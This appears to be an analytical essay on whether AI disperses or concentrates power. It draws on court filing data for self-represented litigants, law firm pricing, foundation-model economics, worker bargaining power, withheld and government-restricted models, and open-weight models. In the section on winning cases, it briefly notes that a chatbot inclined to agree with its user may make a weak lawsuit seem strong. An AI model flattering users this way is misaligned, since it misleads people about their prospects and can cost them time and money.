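People who expect AI to spread power start from the fact that expertise is scarce. Dealing with courts, hospitals and tax offices takes specialized knowledge, and people who lack it must pay a professional, find a charity or give up. With AI, a worker could draft a complaint against an employer, a patient could learn enough to question a treatment, and a small charity could build software it could never afford to commission. They would depend less on gatekeepers such as lawyers and officials. A large company already has lawyers and programmers, so the same AI should add proportionally less to its power.

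Law offers the best test of this argument, because courts record who files a case, whether they have a lawyer and how the case ends. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of the cases. Afterward they filed 16.9%, and by the last quarter of fiscal 2025 their share had reached 22.3%. Their average filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423 cases a quarter after the release, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3%.

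Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in a set of 4.5 million cases. It occurred mainly in types of case that need formulaic documents rather than in more complex ones, as we would expect if AI had made the paperwork easier.

To account for other possible changes in the courts over the same period, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts as a comparison group, since prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is limited because most prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so their rate had little room to rise.

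Cohen-Sasson also checked the text of 12,842 complaints from two large categories of case for signs of AI: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with strong signs of AI rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. About 79% of the complaints with strong signs came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. AI therefore seems to have brought new people to court as well as helping habitual litigants.

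AI may not explain the whole rise. The additional cases make up about 35% of all cases that people without lawyers filed after the release, well above 13.9%. Either many people used AI in ways that left no obvious trace, or other causes contributed. AI use has probably grown since then. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026.

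### From filing a case to winning it

More people are getting into court, but AI does not seem to improve their chances of winning. In Cohen-Sasson's data, freely written complaints with signs of AI contained 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet among the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61% of those with signs of AI and 54% of the rest. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in cases with signs of AI and 8.4% in the rest, but this difference in win rates could easily be chance, because there were only 47 clear judgments in the cases with signs of AI.

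Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the dismissals. AI can supply legal language, but American judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and those have to come from the plaintiff. Cheaper drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may make a weak case seem strong. Many recent cases are still open, so these figures overrepresent the ones that ended quickly.

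Someone who believes that AI spreads power can reply that the number of wins matters as well as the rate. If the number of cases rises by half and the success rate stays the same, the number of wins also rises by half. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* takes Shah and Levy's findings as a hint that AI may be helping people, although its writer had earlier seen little evidence that legal technology does. Levy is more doubtful, saying in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still win extremely rarely and that it is unclear whether they are getting more justice.

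Win rates also leave out settlements. A company may pay a few thousand dollars to end a suit that would cost more to fight, so being able to file gives a plaintiff some leverage. AI may therefore have shifted power to plaintiffs without changing court judgments. But stronger parties, such as landlords and debt collectors, could also gain leverage by using AI to file far more suits against people who cannot afford to answer them.

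Poor people apparently gained access to the courts, but better-off people seem to have gained more. Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who had their court fees waived because they could not afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the total rose so much that these figures still imply roughly 30% more fee-waiver cases each quarter.

### How the other side adapts

Companies are already adjusting to the new lawsuits. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise them to assess each suit early and consistently to control costs. A company that faces hundreds of similar suits can spread the cost of a good procedure across them all, but each plaintiff usually has only one case to learn from.

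Cheaper expertise has not hurt the most expensive law firms either. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest US firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025, although their billed hours hardly rose. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, which may be using AI to compete for work.

Cheap alternatives can raise the price of the best lawyers, as in this simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' argument. Suppose a firm has 60 clients who would each pay up to $500 an hour and 40 who would pay up to $900. Ignoring costs, the firm earns $50,000 for an hour's work per client if it charges $500 and keeps all 100, but only $36,000 at $900, so it charges $500. If 40 of the price-sensitive clients then leave for cheaper firms that use AI, charging $500 would earn only $30,000 from the remaining 60, so the firm raises its price to $900. The clients who left pay less, but anyone who still hires this firm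 pays 80% more.

In this example, the firm's total revenue falls, so the model alone does not explain the 13% growth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the shift between firms began before generative AI. They work for micro1, an AI company that publishes some of the legal tests they cite, but the figures on courts and revenue do not depend on those tests.

There is little sign so far that AI has reduced companies' need for outside lawyers. Among privately employed American lawyers, 29.0% worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. One possible reason is that AI is still unreliable at long legal tasks. In October 2026, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks on one demanding test. More reliable models could reduce people's dependence on lawyers much further, but they could also strengthen the law firms and companies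 that devote the most computing power to them.

### Economies of scale

The case for concentration begins with the cost of training AI models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more user costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with a billion users has to recover $1 from each, while a rival with 10 million users has to recover $100. Korinek and Vipra extend the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which also examines the risk that AI companies will use their position to take over neighboring markets.

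Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that AI companies want direct contact with users, because a company that handles everything a person does on a computer is hard to leave. They would therefore rather replace software companies than supply them. A software company that builds its product on another company's AI may then have to compete with its supplier.

The best reply to the concern about concentration is that several companies are competing hard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl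 Shapiro's warning that a concentrated market does not prove market power, since efficient firms may be winning customers. The price a company can charge before its customers leave is better evidence of market power than its market share.

Competition protects customers from high prices, but it protects them less from decisions that all the leading companies have reason to make, such as keeping their best models for themselves. A market with four or five suppliers still leaves control of the technology with very few people.

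### Workers' bargaining power

AI could also concentrate power by making employers less dependent on workers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only when new technology makes employers want more workers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, textile machinery greatly increased output, but most workers' pay rose little for decades. It rose later, as technology created new kinds of work and workers formed unions and gained the vote.

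AI could make strikes less effective. If workers produce 80% of a company's output, they can stop most of it by walking out. If AI takes over enough of the work that they produce only 20%, the company can keep running until the strike ends. Giving each worker a free chatbot would not restore their bargaining power, even if it made them all better at the job.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have reason to listen to citizens partly because governments depend on their taxes and work. If AI supplied most of that income and labor, this reason would weaken, and people could lose influence without anyone deliberately taking it.

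Optimists can answer that AI also gives workers better alternatives. Someone who can start a business without first hiring an accountant and a programmer can more credibly threaten to quit. AI might also help workers organize, and ten people with a strength of 10 each match an opponent with a strength of 100 if they act together. These replies are plausible for people whose work AI assists, but much less convincing if AI comes to do nearly all paid work, because then the new business would not need its founder's labor either.

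### Models that stay inside companies

The public cannot use everything AI companies have built. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains, and the improvement was smaller than that of its previous major model.

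Other models go only to selected customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to a smaller group because of that model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models that can hack.

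In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable models) until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.

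Amodei (2026) gives a serious reason for such delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the developer's safeguards determine whether someone can use an AI to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Releasing a model to everyone would also strengthen attackers, and a hospital that loses its records to one of them gains no power from the release. Limiting employees' use also narrows the gap between the company and the public. So a pause may well be the right decision, but the company makes it, and people outside have access only on the company's terms.

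Amodei would like the law to settle some of these questions, and suggests that Congress could let a federal center decide when training should pause. This would give the public some say through its representatives, but it would also strengthen the government's control over a technology that people might want to use against it.

### Access that others can withdraw

A government order has already led a company to shut off a leading model for everyone. In mid-June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic said in a statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026)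 reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month.

The practical harm was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working and customers could turn to competitors. A country that had built its schools or public services around one of the two models would have been worse off. Estonia's experts had warned about this kind of dependence on a foreign supplier.

Suppliers can also reduce what people get without cutting them off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model and changed course after criticism. This can be harder to resist than an open refusal, because users who do not know they are getting weaker answers have no reason to go elsewhere.

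The criticism had an effect, which supports the optimists' view that customers have some power. In September, Anthropic cut prices and changed its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Such customers can switch suppliers easily, but a shopkeeper who knows only one free chatbot, or a pupil whose school has chosen one, has less choice.

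### Open-weight models as a form of ownership

Open-weight models are the best protection against a company withdrawing access. Downloading one is much closer to owning a tool than to renting one, because the copy keeps working even if its maker goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its mind about offering the model.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what such ownership allows. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. Large companies had little reason to make these tools, and no distant supplier can turn them off.

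The open models that people can own are also close to the best closed ones they can rent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

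The real gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones.

A three-month gap matters more for some uses than for others. A tenant writing to a landlord loses little by using an older model, but a hospital defending its computers may lose a great deal if the attacker has a better one. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because they make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. Ownership therefore spreads capability widely after a delay, but whoever has the newest model keeps an advantage in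 contests that depend on having the better model.

Owning a model is also of little use without a computer that can run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 550 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Most people who use a model of this size will have to rent the hardware. They still gain some independence, because many companies can run the same open model, so a customer who loses one host can move to another. Smaller models run on cheap devices but can do less.

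People can keep the open models they already have, but the supply of new ones is less secure. Companies can stop releasing them, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. People can modify these models but could not rebuild them from scratch, so they still depend on a few companies for the next generation. The permanence that keeps existing copies available also means that no one can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

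### What giveaway trials cannot show

Trials of giveaways compare recipients with non-recipients, so they can't be used to detect effects that are the same for both groups. Suppose an AI adviser raises a shopkeeper's profit by $10 a month, but once every shop has one, competition forces prices down and cuts each shopkeeper's profit by $15 a month. A small trial would show a gain of $10 a month, but a national program would leave shopkeepers $5 a month worse off and their customers better off.

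These trials also did not study the provider. In Kenya, researchers recorded the owners' sales and profits, but not whether the owners came to depend on the adviser or what its supplier could later charge them. Researchers mostly left out governments too. The study of Romania's vouchers is a partial exception, because it measured how much political support the parties in office gained, but not what they did with it.

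Researchers could study markets by offering AI to every shop in randomly chosen towns, then tracking prices as well as profits there and in other towns. To study dependence, they could wait for interruptions like the one in June 2026 and compare firms that relied on the disabled models with similar firms that used others. If the affected firms switched quickly and lost little, suppliers would have less power over their customers than the pessimists fear.

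Measuring how AI affects a contest requires an experiment that follows both sides. Researchers could offer tenants AI help with eviction cases in randomly chosen courts, then record how many tenants kept their homes and how much landlords spent on lawyers and their own AI. The experiment would have to run for several years, because landlords who lost more cases in the first year would have good reason to prepare better for the second.
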